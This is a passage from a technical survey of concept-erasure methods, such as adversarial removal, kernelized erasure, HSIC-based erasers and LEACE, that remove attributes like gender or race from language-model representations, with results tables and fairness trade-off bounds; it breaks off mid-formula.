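The adversary had more information to remove when race and sentiment were correlated in the training data. In that setting, the attacker's accuracy was 73.5% without an adversary, 60.6% with one and 58.6% with five. Enlarging the single adversary increased the leak, raising attackers' accuracy to between 63.8% and 69.4%.

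Adversarial training might still work despite these failures. If the adversary were trained perfectly, it would be the best classifier in V, so its failure would mean that every classifier in V fails. But an adversary that trains for a few steps at a time against a changing encoder may be far from the best, and making V larger doesn't fix that.

### Do the leaks hold for other data?

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) questioned what the attackers had learned. They repeated the experiments on gender and age. After adversarial training, the attackers still beat chance on 10,000 held-out tweets by users who did not appear in the training data, scoring 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age.

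The same attackers were then tested on text from other collections: two more sets of tweets, plus blogs, hotel reviews and other social media posts. Accuracy on gender was between 48.3% and 52.6%. Accuracy on age was about 50% for reviews and social media, and 55.1% for blogs. Attackers on encoders trained without an adversary did little better, with accuracy on age falling from 67.9% on the original collection to about 51% on the others.

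Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers relied on correlations specific to one dataset. A word such as *bling* may indicate one age group in reviews of accessories and another in reviews of films. A leak that exists only in one sample is unlikely to bias decisions about new people, so they recommend testing attackers on new samples and in other domains.

This is a fair objection to calling the encoder biased in general, but it is a weaker defense of adversarial removal. Barrett and colleagues did not revisit race, where the attackers had scored highest, and they describe their results as orthogonal to the finding that adversarial training sometimes fails to remove bias. They also trained every attacker on the original collection. An attacker trained on labeled blogs might find other patterns in the blog vectors, so low transferred scores don't establish that those vectors are guarded.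 Guardedness is always relative to a population, and an attacker trained on labeled examples from that population can use patterns that don't hold elsewhere.

### Linear erasure as a game

Kernel erasure avoids neural adversaries. It builds on RLACE, the method that Iskander and colleagues attacked in the previous section. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, define RLACE as a game between a linear classifier with weights θ and an eraser that chooses a projection P:

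min over θ, max over P of Σ L(zᵢ, θᵀPxᵢ).

The classifier lowers the loss and the eraser raises it. The eraser can delete only k dimensions, with k fixed in advance, so it can't raise the loss by deleting everything.

For squared error and a numerical concept, deleting a single direction, that of the covariance between X and Z, solves the game exactly. In the earlier example with x₂ = x₁ + Z, this erases Z in one step, whereas iterative nullspace projection needs two.

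For logistic regression there is no such formula, and the set of projections is awkward to search. Halfway between the projection that deletes the first coordinate and the one that deletes the second is a matrix that halves both, which is not a projection. RLACE admits these intermediate matrices too. It then repeats three steps:

1. Change θ slightly to lower the loss.
2. Change P slightly to raise it.
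3. Replace P with the nearest matrix in the enlarged set.

Two checks work for a linear game but not for a neural adversary such as Elazar and Goldberg's. First, once P is fixed, training a new logistic regression is a convex problem, so it comes close to the best classifier in its class. Second, comparing the class means shows whether any linear predictor can succeed under a convex loss.

### Moving the game into a feature space

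Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tried to keep this advantage while removing nonlinear information. A kernel's similarity score for two vectors is the dot product of two longer lists of features, κ(x, y) = Φ(x)·Φ(y). For vectors with two coordinates, the kernel (x·y + 1)² corresponds to the list

Φ(x) = (1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂).

A kernel machine is a linear classifier on this list, Φ(x), so running the linear game on Φ(x) instead of x should protect against it. For the four points on the square, the average lists for women and men differ only in the last entry. Running the game removes that entry, and no linear predictor on the remaining entries does better than chance under a convex loss.

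Other kernels have infinitely long lists of features, so Ravfogel and colleagues approximated each kernel with 1,024 features. The erasure worked almost perfectly within this approximate feature space. A linear classifier trained on the erased features was 50.59% accurate, while always guessing the majority class would be 50.58% accurate.

But users of a word embedding need ordinary vectors, and there may be no vector with the erased features. On the square, it would need x₁² = x₂² = 1 and x₁x₂ = 0, which is impossible. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained a network f to find vectors that come close, by minimizing

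‖PΦ(x) − Φ(f(x))‖² + ‖(I − P)Φ(f(x))‖².

The first term is small if the new vector's features match the erased ones, and the second is small if the new vector contains little of what the game deleted.

This compromise can undo the erasure completely. For the corner (1, 1), the sum is lowest at about (0.69, 0.69), and the other three corners move inward in the same way. The corners now form a smaller square, and the same kernel machine still separates women from men without error.

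### Results for seven kernels

Erasure protected word vectors better than it protected the square, at least against the kernel used to erase them. Ravfogel and colleagues used the GloVe vectors of the male and female words from the earlier experiments on iterative nullspace projection. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel were more than 99% accurate. The second column of the table gives the accuracy of an attacker with the same kernel and settings as the eraser. The other attackers have fixed settings that differ from the eraser's even when the kernel type is the same. The neural network attacker has one hidden layer of 128 units. All figures are averages over the eraser's settings and four runs.

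| Eraser's kernel | Same kernel and settings | Polynomial | RBF | Laplace | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| RBF | 69% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 93% | 89% | 97% |
| Mixture, learned weights | 69% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Mixture, equal weights | 49% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 97% |

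After linear erasure, nonlinear attackers recovered gender almost as well as before. The paper's introduction reports over 99% accuracy for a kernel classifier in this case, but its results show 93% to 98%, depending on the kernel. Replacing the linear eraser with a nonlinear one barely changed these attackers' accuracy, and did not change the neural network's.

Changing the width of the RBF kernel, which is set by a number γ, was enough to recover gender. After erasure with γ = 0.1, a classifier with γ = 0.1 was 49% accurate, but one with γ = 0.3 was 96% accurate.

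The matching RBF attacker's accuracy, which averaged 69%, also varied widely with γ: it was 49% for γ = 0.1, 68% for γ = 0.15 and 89% for γ = 0.2. The game had brought a linear classifier on the approximate features close to chance in every case, so these leaks must come from the approximation or from the step back to ordinary vectors.

An attacker with a sigmoid kernel predicted gender with 49% accuracy after every kind of erasure, including linear erasure. Testing with this attacker alone would have made all seven erasers look successful, even though the neural network recovered gender with 97% accuracy after each one.

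Kernel erasure also did no better than linear erasure on a word-association test, which measures whether male names are closer to scientific terms, relative to artistic ones, than female names are. The score fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 for every kernel, including the linear one.

### Why protection stays with one kernel

Ravfogel and colleagues hypothesized that some kernel captures gender completely, so that erasing gender in its feature space would prevent every other classifier from recovering it. Their results contradict this, and they note that different kernels, and different settings of the same kernel, define different features.

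A kernel can miss information about Z, as in the cube from an earlier section, where Z is the sign of x₁x₂x₃. The features of the kernel (x·y + 1)² include products of at most two coordinates, so the game deletes nothing. The features of (x·y + 1)³ also include x₁x₂x₃, so a linear classifier on them predicts Z perfectly.

Protection can also fail within the eraser's own feature space. Akbari and colleagues note that linearly erasing a concept in that space protects it only against linear adversaries there, and leaves any nonlinear pattern in the same features. On the square, the game deletes the feature x₁x₂ but keeps x₁ and x₂, so a classifier can recover the deleted feature by multiplying the other two.

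These problems can also arise with the RBF kernel. Its list of features is so rich that two groups of vectors with exactly the same average list must have the same distribution, so no classifier could tell them apart, but this holds only for lists computed from actual vectors. The game equalizes the averages of projected lists, which generally don't belong to any vector, and the network f then returns vectors whose own lists only approximate the projected ones. Akbari and colleagues instead measure the dependence that remains in the erased vectors themselves, and train their eraser to reduce it.

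## What does removal against every classifier require, and what does it cost?

A concept is safe from every classifier only if the erased vectors are statistically independent of it. To see why, take two equally large groups, and let p₁ and p₀ be the densities of the women's and the men's vectors after erasure. The best possible attacker guesses, at each point, the group with the higher density there. Its accuracy is

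½ ∫ max(p₁, p₀) dx = ½ + ½ TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the integral of |p₁ − p₀|. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Any difference between the distributions therefore lets some classifier score above 50%. With unequal groups, accuracy can hide a difference, as it can for rare attributes such as baldness, but the best predictor's log loss still improves.

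Like mutual information, total variation (TV) depends on probability densities that are unknown for actual neural representations. Testing with trained classifiers can't prove removal either, because an untested classifier might still recover the information. Several recent erasure methods therefore minimize a measure of dependence that can be estimated from a sample without training a classifier.

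### Covariance between functions

X and Z are independent exactly when f(X) and g(Z) have zero covariance for every pair of functions f and g. If X and Z are dependent, some region contains a larger share of the women's vectors than of the men's. Let f be 1 inside that region and 0 outside, and let g be 1 for women and 0 for men. Then f(X) and g(Z) have positive covariance. In the square of four points, neither coordinate covaries with gender, but the function f(x) = x₁x₂ does.

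A search over all functions would be useless on a finite sample. As Akbari and colleagues note, a function with a sharp peak at each woman's vector yields a nonzero value even if X and Z are independent. They restrict the search to smooth functions by means of a kernel. Each list of weights w on the kernel's features Φ(x) defines a function f(x) = w·Φ(x). Limiting w to length one excludes functions with very sharp peaks. With features Ψ(z) for the label and g(z) = v·Ψ(z), the covariance is

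Cov(f(X), g(Z)) = vᵀCw, where C = E[(Ψ(Z) − E[Ψ(Z)])(Φ(X) − E[Φ(X)])ᵀ].

C holds the covariance of every label feature with every vector feature. The largest covariance that any pair f and g can reach is the largest singular value of C. The Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) adds up the squares of all the singular values, which is the same as adding up the squared entries of C. It is zero only if no pair of functions in the two families has any covariance. For n examples, the estimate is

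HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH).

K is the n × n table of similarities between vectors, L is the same table for labels, and H is the matrix that subtracts averages.

For a binary concept, HSIC is a constant times ‖m₁ − m₀‖², where m₁ and m₀ are the mean feature vectors of the two classes. With a linear kernel (the ordinary dot product), the features are the coordinates themselves, so HSIC is zero exactly when the class means are equal, which is the condition for linear guardedness.

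### When zero means independence

A kernel is characteristic if any two distributions with the same average feature list are identical. The kernel (x·y + 1)² isn't characteristic, since the two classes in the earlier cube example have the same average feature list but different distributions. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), is.

This is because averaging this kernel over a group blurs the group's distribution. The average similarity between a point t and the women's vectors is proportional to the density at t of a woman's vector plus Gaussian noise of width σ. If women and men have the same average feature list, their blurred densities agree everywhere. Blurring multiplies a distribution's Fourier transform by the noise's, which is never zero for Gaussian noise. Dividing by the noise's transform therefore recovers the original distributions, so they must agree too. HSIC is zero exactly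 when X and Z are independent, provided the kernel for the vectors is characteristic and the label kernel distinguishes the classes.

HSIC can be small even when a classifier can tell the groups apart. The squared distance ‖m₁ − m₀‖² equals the average similarity among women, plus that among men, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. For the square and σ = 1, it is 0.51 + 0.51 − 2 · 0.135, or about 0.75. For σ = 10, it is 0.0004, although a classifier can still separate the women from the men without error. Shrinking the square to a tenth of its size while keeping σ = 1 gives the same value. An eraser could therefore lower HSIC by scaling down its output, so Simai and colleagues rescale every erased vector to length one before they compute HSIC. Akbari and colleagues normalize each vector for the same reason.

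### Erasing against one probe after another

Some nonlinear erasers don't measure dependence at all. Iskander and colleagues, who attacked linear erasure in *Shielded Representations*, also proposed a method of their own in that paper, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP). It trains a neural probe f whose score is positive for one class and negative for the other, then moves each vector toward the boundary where the score is zero:

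x ← x − f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖².

For a linear probe without a constant term, this is exactly the step of iterative nullspace projection. The next round trains a new probe on the moved vectors.

*MANCE* keeps this loop but restricts the direction of each move. Its premise is that vectors from natural inputs lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and that moves off this surface damage other information. Each round does the following for every vector:

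1. Find its nearest neighbours among the unedited vectors, and compute the main directions in which they vary.
2. Project the probe's gradient onto those directions, giving more weight to directions with more variation.
3. Move the vector along the result, by at most a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours.

The method runs for 60 rounds, with a new probe every eight. Its strongest variant, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes two directions in which the class covariances differ.

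Both methods can defeat a long series of probes, but neither has a term that is zero only when the representation is independent of the attribute being removed. Their success is therefore only shown against neural networks like the ones they train.

### Matching the distributions

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* presents LEOPARD, a method that minimizes ‖m₁ − m₀‖² with a Gaussian kernel. The eraser is an orthogonal projection P = UUᵀ, where U has r columns. Gradient descent adjusts U to bring the classes' average features together, while a penalty keeps its columns nearly perpendicular and close to length one. A final step replaces the result with the nearest orthogonal projection. For more than two classes, LEOPARD sums the distances between all pairs.

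The rank r sets how many dimensions to delete. The projection preserves distances within the remaining dimensions, and the deleted ones can't be reconstructed from the output alone. For the square, dropping one coordinate is enough, because x₁ alone is independent of gender. But a projection can succeed only if the concept lies in a limited number of directions, which it doesn't in the earlier example of a narrow and a wide Gaussian cloud.

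Because matching by a Gaussian kernel does not explicitly align the class means, a variant of LEOPARD applies an orthogonal version of LEACE first.

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, replaces the projection with a small neural network and adds terms for what should survive. Write X′ for the erased vector and Y for a task label such as profession. The network minimizes

HSIC(X′, Z) − a·HSIC(X′, X) − b·HSIC(X′, X_prev) − c·HSIC(X′, Y),

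where X_prev is its input in the current round and a, b and c are weights. The version without task labels omits the last term.

A second step finds smooth functions of X′ that have zero covariance with the concept but as much covariance as possible with the original vector, the previous one and the task label. This is an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution. The outputs of the best functions become the input of a new network, and the two steps repeat. The repetition matters because with a single network, of either one or four hidden layers, the accuracy of gender attackers fell at first but then levelled off and oscillated above chance.

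### Rebuilding the vector from what is left

Simai and colleagues keep the HSIC penalty for the concept but preserve other information through reconstruction. An encoder turns X into a code X′ of 512 numbers, and a decoder estimates X from the code and the person's true gender. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of HSIC(X′, Z).

Since the decoder is given the gender, the code doesn't need to contain it. In the square, the encoder could output only x₁, and the decoder could recover x₂ by multiplying x₁ by 1 for women and −1 for men.

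A short derivation shows why reconstruction is the right target. The code is a function of X, so it has no more information about the pair (X, Z) than about X alone. Splitting that information with the chain rule gives

I(X;X′) = I(Z;X′) + I(X;X′|Z).

If the code is independent of the concept, the first term on the right is zero, and what remains is

I(X;X′) = H(X|Z) − H(X|X′,Z).

The term H(X|Z) depends only on the data, so the encoder keeps the most information by making H(X|X′,Z) as small as possible. H(X|X′,Z) is zero when the decoder reconstructs X perfectly. Obliviator instead maximizes HSIC(X′, X), which is a less direct way to keep information. Multiplying the code by a constant changes its HSIC but not the information it contains, and Simai and colleagues use this to construct pairs of variables with equal HSIC and different mutual information.

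### Results on the same vectors

Simai and colleagues tested their method and Obliviator on the same short biographies, with the same frozen language-model vectors and attackers. The attackers were networks with five hidden layers. They trained each attacker three times and kept the highest accuracy. Always guessing "male" gives 53.7% accuracy. The table shows how accurately a classifier can still predict profession at roughly equal levels of gender leakage.

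| Vectors from | Gender accuracy | Profession, encoder–decoder | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56% without task labels, 61% with |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56% to 65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57% | 76% | 50% to 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66% to 74% |

The encoder–decoder used no profession labels and still kept more information about profession than the version of Obliviator that did. LEOPARD, also tested on BERT, either left more information about gender or lost more about profession than the encoder–decoder did. The comparison is fair in that all methods used the same data and attackers, but all the runs come from the paper that introduced the encoder–decoder, which reports the best of five training runs for each method.

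*MANCE* separately compares erasers on the 39 combinations of language model and concept described earlier. It limits how many points an eraser may lower accuracy on a second task, then reports the attacker's accuracy above chance at the best step within that limit. "Settings at chance" is the number of combinations where the attacker's accuracy is within half a point of chance, out of those where the eraser stayed within the limit.

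| Eraser | Leakage, 1-point limit | Settings at chance | Leakage, 5-point limit | Settings at chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 4 of 37 | 9.4 | 4 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |
| MANCE++ without the restriction on directions | 5.7 | 7 of 20 | 10.0 | 11 of 32 |

The last row supports staying near the natural vectors, since a similar procedure with unrestricted steps did much worse. MANCE++'s advantage over Obliviator was largest for gender. At the 5-point limit, it reached chance in 12 of 13 models, while Obliviator reached it in none.

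The 0.0 figure is less convincing as evidence of independence, because *MANCE* chose the best step using the same 2,400 test examples on which it reports results, which biases the result toward chance. The attacker was also the small, briefly trained network that, as shown earlier, can fail on vectors that still reveal gender. The figures for Obliviator are uncertain too, because another table in the paper puts it within the 1-point limit in only 13 settings, all of them at chance.

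The two comparisons can't be merged into one ranking because neither paper tested the other's method and the setups differed. *MANCE* used vectors from middle layers and 7,200 training examples per setting, while the other experiments used different layers, far more biographies and stronger attackers.

### The ideal optimum and the trained eraser

Simai and colleagues prove a theorem about their objective. It assumes that the vector X is a one-to-one function of the concept and a variable U that is independent of the concept. If the decoder reconstructs X perfectly and the code is independent of the concept, then the code is "perfectly nonlinearly guarded", meaning that no classifier can predict the concept from it and no other code computed from X and independent of the concept retains more information.

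The protection in this conclusion follows directly from the premise, because independence is one of the two conditions. The theorem adds that a code meeting both conditions keeps all the information it can. It does not show that training will produce such a code, as Simai and colleagues acknowledge. Akbari and colleagues likewise call a theoretical guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure an open problem, although they describe Obliviator's erasure as full.

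A trained eraser can fall short of the ideal one for three reasons. Training minimizes HSIC on a sample, and HSIC can be higher in the population. The loss isn't convex, so training may stop at a poor solution. Both HSIC-based methods also replace the Gaussian kernel's infinite list of features with a finite random selection, between 1,500 and 6,000 features for Obliviator and 16,384 for the encoder–decoder. For any finite list of features, two different distributions can have the same averages, so the proof that zero HSIC means independence doesn't apply to the approximation used in training.

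Simai and colleagues also tested directly for independence, using the exact kernel and held-out data. They shuffled the concept labels 500 times to see how large HSIC becomes by chance, and rejected independence if the unshuffled value was among the top 5%. They ran the test on 20 separate samples of each size.

| Task and vectors (concept: race) | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
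| Mention of another user, original BERT | 20 of 20 rejected | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Mention of another user, after erasure | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Sentiment, original BERT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Sentiment, after erasure | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If the erased vectors were independent of race, about one test in 20 would reject by chance. The 13 and 10 rejections show that they are almost certainly not independent. The erasure removed most of the dependence, since HSIC fell by a factor of at least 84 in one task and 67 in the other. But tests on only 1,000 tweets would have given no evidence that the vectors still depended on race.

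### When every attack fails

While testing a single encoder with four hidden layers, Akbari and colleagues found another low score that came from a failed attack. Their neural attackers predicted gender from the encoder's output no better than chance, but a kernel machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel was about 80% accurate. When they reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the neural attackers, the attackers did about as well as the kernel machine.

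For this reason they attacked every eraser with three training runs of a network and seven settings of a kernel machine, and reported the highest accuracy. This is a much better test than one small network, but another kind of classifier might still recover the information. For example, the encoder–decoder's main results rely on a five-layer network, which Simai and colleagues chose as the strongest in a search. On the tweets about mentioning other users, where chance is 50.1%, an additional four-layer network predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, a kernel machine with 56.0%, and a simple vote among nearest neighbours with 57.3%.

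Akbari and colleagues also propose checking whether a flexible classifier can fit even its own training data. This should be difficult if the two groups overlap. After Obliviator was applied, the training accuracy of a five-layer network fell to nearly chance. They acknowledge that this result depends on how flexible the network is, since a sufficiently flexible classifier can usually memorize points in a high-dimensional space.

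Testing with more attackers and more data rules out more of the ways gender could still be encoded, but never all of them. Suppose one coordinate is uniform between 0 and 1, and the gender is "female" whenever its twelfth decimal digit is even. Women's and men's vectors then alternate in bands a trillionth wide. A smooth classifier can't distinguish the two groups, and neither can a kernel independence test with an ordinary kernel width and a realistic sample. But someone who knows about the digit can use it to read every person's gender. For any test and sample size, some bands are narrow enough to defeat the test, so no test on a sample can establish exact independence without assumptions about the distributions.

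### Bounds that hold for any attacker

Some restrictions on an eraser make it possible to prove an upper limit on the accuracy of every attacker, including ones nobody has tried. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2022) does this with invertible networks whose output densities can be computed exactly from the input densities. It uses a separate network for each group, because passing both groups through the same invertible map would leave them exactly as distinguishable as before. The two output densities can then be used to estimate TV, and no attacker's accuracy on equally large groups can exceed ½ + ½ TV. The weakness is that the output densities are exact only relative to the assumed densities of the original vectors, which have to be estimated from data.

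*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) avoids estimating densities. Its encoder sorts all inputs into a finite number of cells and outputs only the cell, so an attacker has nothing else to work with. Suppose there are four cells and equally many women and men:

| Cell | Share of women | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 25% |
| D | 10% | 15% |

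The differences add up to 20 points, so TV is 0.10 and no attacker can exceed 55% accuracy if these shares are exact. If they come from a fresh sample of 10,000 women and 10,000 men, a standard bound on sampling error raises the limit to about 57%, with 95% confidence. This limit applies to neural networks, kernel machines and methods not yet invented, as long as future people come from the same population.

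Using only four cells loses detail, because they can carry at most 2 bits about a person. With 1,000 cells the maximum is about 10 bits, but each cell then contains few people, so the same inequality adds nearly 19 points to the limit on accuracy instead of 2. Obliviator and the encoder–decoder produce continuous vectors, which have no such finite table, so their results are measured rather than certified.

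### The cost in task accuracy

Independence guarantees that any decision based on the vectors has the same rate in every group, including decisions that apply a threshold, which linear guardedness doesn't cover. In the tweet data on mentions of other users, Obliviator reduced the gap in prediction rates between the two race groups from 0.219 to 0.006. But if the correct answers have different rates in the two groups, equal prediction rates necessarily produce errors.

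Suppose a task label is positive for 80% of one group and 20% of the other. A predictor that uses only independent vectors gives a positive answer to the same share q of each group. Its error rate in the first group is at least |0.8 − q|, since that is the share of answers that would have to change to match the true rate, and in the second group it is at least |0.2 − q|. For every q,

|0.8 − q| + |0.2 − q| ≥ 0.6.

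The two error rates add up to at least 0.6, so with equally large groups the average error is at least 30%. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved this bound in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. It holds for any eraser and any language model, because the proof doesn't depend on how the vectors were computed. However, the bound treats the recorded labels as correct. If they come from past discrimination, a predictor that departs from them may be more accurate about the outcome of interest.

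Allowing a little leakage relaxes the bound only slightly. If the erased vectors have a TV of 0.14, which corresponds to the 57% limit in the certificate above, the rates of positive answers can differ by at most 0.14. The two error rates still add up to at least 0.46, an average of 23%.

Akbari and colleagues measured this trade-off by changing how strongly race and sentiment were related in a set of tweets. In the most skewed version, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. The table shows how accurately a classifier could predict sentiment as Obliviator lowered the attackers' accuracy on race.

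| Attackers' accuracy on race | 50% split | 60% split | 70% split | 80% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Nearly complete erasure lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one point when race and sentiment were unrelated, and by almost 15 points when the relation was strongest. If happy and sad tweets are equally common, the 80% split has the same rates as the example above, so exact independence would allow at most 70% accuracy on data with this skew. The measured accuracy of 57.8% is lower partly because the vectors didn't predict sentiment very well even before erasure.

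Akbari and colleagues stress that the trade-off depends on how well the sample represents the population. If race and sentiment are related only in the sample, the bound doesn't apply to the population, and the eraser discards information about sentiment for no benefit.

On the biographies, profession accuracy falls more for each point of gender accuracy removed near the end of training. A classifier could predict gender from BERT's original vectors with more than 99% accuracy and profession with 80.5%. After 200 passes of training, Simai and colleagues' encoder–decoder had reduced gender accuracy to 60.4% and profession accuracy by about four points. Another 300 passes reduced gender accuracy by only 5.7 more points, to 54.7%, and profession accuracy by about another four. Obliviator spends most of its computing time on the final reduction. On the same kind of vectors, without task labels,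 it took 483 seconds to reduce gender accuracy to chance, including 324 seconds for the last step from 60%.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the language model. In Akbari and colleagues' own experiments, Obliviator used profession labels and erased gender from DeepSeek's vectors with only a mild loss of accuracy on profession. They conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and isn't necessarily inherent in the world. The conclusion is right about the loss beyond Zhao and Gordon's bound, since better vectors can reduce that loss. The bound is the same for every model because it depends only on how differently women and men are distributed over professions.

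### The cost in bits

The minimum loss looks much smaller when measured in bits. As derived above, an independent code can keep at most H(X|Z) bits about the original vector, so it loses at least I(X;Z) bits. For a binary concept, this minimum is at most 1 bit. In the square, the original vector has 2 bits, gender accounts for 1, and the code x₁ keeps the other. The two measures are compatible because the lost bit may be the one the task depends on.

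Simai and colleagues illustrated this with artificial data. They generated each vector from three independent, normally distributed numbers and a concept with four equally common values, and made the concept depend increasingly on the first number. At every strength of dependence, an attacker's accuracy in predicting the concept after erasure stayed near the 25% chance level, and the other two numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable. The first number became gradually less recoverable as the concept depended more on it.

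*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) examines the conditions on the data and the eraser under which perfect erasure retains the most information possible. A deterministic eraser, which always gives the same output for the same input, can't always reach this maximum. Suppose there are only five possible vectors. Women have one of two, each with probability ½, and men have one of three others, each with probability ⅓. For the output to be independent of gender, each possible output must be equally likely for women and men. But any output the eraser gives women has probability ½ or 1 among women, and any output it gives men has probability ⅓, ⅔ or 1 among men. The only shared value is 1, so the eraser must give everyone the same output, which retains no information.

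Adding randomness solves the problem. The eraser assigns each of the women's two vectors to one half of the interval from 0 to 1, and each of the men's three vectors to one third of it. It then outputs a random point from the part assigned to the person's vector. The output is uniform over the whole interval for both women and men, so it contains no information about gender. But the point and the gender together determine the original vector, so the output keeps all of H(X|Z), about 1.29 bits. Obliviator, LEOPARD, MANCE and the encoder–decoder are deterministic once trained. Continuous vectors constrain these methods less than the discrete vectors in this example would, because the methods can stretch one group's distribution until it matches the other's.

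## Is linear erasure enough if the only reader is a downstream classifier or a later layer?

Most of the attackers so far were networks trained on thousands of labels to recover the concept. In many applications, nobody mounts such an attack. The erased vectors go to a downstream classifier trained for another task, such as predicting a profession, or to the next layer of the model that produced them. Linear erasure protects the concept from a linear reader with only two possible outputs, provided that no linear classifier can predict the concept more accurately than always guessing the majority class. A reader with three or more possible outputs, or with a nonlinear layer, can still recover the concept.

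### The argument from linear encoding

A model can use gender only if its hidden states carry information about gender. *LEACE* concludes that if no classifier in a class V can predict gender from those states, the model can't use gender either, as long as V is expressive enough relative to the model. The argument for defining erasure linearly is that linear classifiers are expressive enough.

Linear erasure is plausibly enough for the last step of a model. Logistic regression, a common downstream classifier, is linear, and so is the last layer of a language model, which turns the final hidden state into one score for each word in its vocabulary. For earlier layers, *LEACE* cites interpretability research, which has found that networks often encode features as directions or flat subspaces. If a layer reads gender from one direction, erasing that direction removes the information the layer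 uses.

*LEACE* also conjectures that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear attacker without damaging the vectors, unless the editor knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could hold the concept in encrypted form. The nonlinear erasers of the previous section brought their attackers close to chance with moderate damage to the vectors, but none came with a proof that the edited vectors were independent of the concept, so they don't refute the conjecture.

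### Erasing at every layer

Erasing a concept at one layer leaves later layers free to compute it again from the rest of the sentence. *Amnesic Probing* could edit only one layer at a time, because iterative nullspace projection deletes so many dimensions that using it at several layers turns the model's output into gibberish. LEACE deletes far fewer, which makes it possible to erase at every layer, a procedure that *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing:

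1. Fit LEACE on the vectors that enter the first layer, and apply it to them.
2. Run the erased vectors through that layer, fit a new eraser on the result, and apply it.
3. Continue in the same way to the last layer.

The order matters because editing one layer changes the vectors that every later layer receives, so erasers fitted on the unedited model would no longer match them.

*LEACE* scrubbed part of speech from seven language models in Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia families. It fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested them on the same number, using part-of-speech tags assigned by software. The table gives the average number of bits each model needs to predict one byte of text, so higher numbers mean worse predictions. The random control deletes the same number of dimensions in random directions. SAL (spectral attribute removal) is an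 older method that also guarantees linear guardedness but ignores correlations between coordinates.

| Model | Unedited | Random control | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
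| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

*LEACE* takes this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. It adds that using SAL alone would have exaggerated the effect, because SAL also damages other useful features. LEACE's own results may be exaggerated in the same way. A predictor that uses only token frequencies, without context, needs 2.66 bits on the Pythia text. Three of the four scrubbed Pythia models did worse than that, which is hard to explain by the loss of grammar alone. The random control doesn't rule out damage to other features, because random directions seldom coincide with anything important.

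The experiment shows that models use linearly encoded information about part of speech. *LEACE* measured how much scrubbing this information worsened the models' predictions but did not test the scrubbed vectors for the tags with a nonlinear probe, so the models may still have had access to part of speech.

### Yes-or-no decisions

In their paper on log-linear guardedness, Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether a downstream linear classifier's predictions can reveal a concept that its input guards. The data-processing inequality rules this out for an unrestricted observer, but it doesn't hold for linear observers. They proved that the protection still carries over when both the concept and the downstream label are binary.

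Their theorem concerns thresholded predictors, which compute a linear score and give one of two fixed probabilities, such as 90% or 10%, depending on the sign of the score. If such predictors can extract less than ε bits about gender from the vectors, they can extract less than ε bits from the downstream predictions.

The proof composes two classifiers. Suppose the downstream classifier outputs "yes" when θ·x + φ > 0, and a second predictor predicts gender from that output. The second predictor can follow only four rules: always predict "woman", always predict "man", predict "woman" only after a yes, or predict "woman" only after a no. The first two ignore the vector. The third is the downstream classifier with "yes" relabeled "woman", and the fourth is the same classifier with the signs of θ and φ reversed. All four are therefore thresholded linear predictors on the original vectors, so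 the best such predictor on the vectors does at least as well as the best predictor on the outputs. The proof assumes that no vector lies exactly on the boundary.

The condition on the vectors is more demanding than it looks. With only two possible probabilities, δ and 1 − δ, all correct guesses have one penalty and all wrong guesses another. If δ is the larger probability, the information is

(a − m) · log₂(δ / (1 − δ)),

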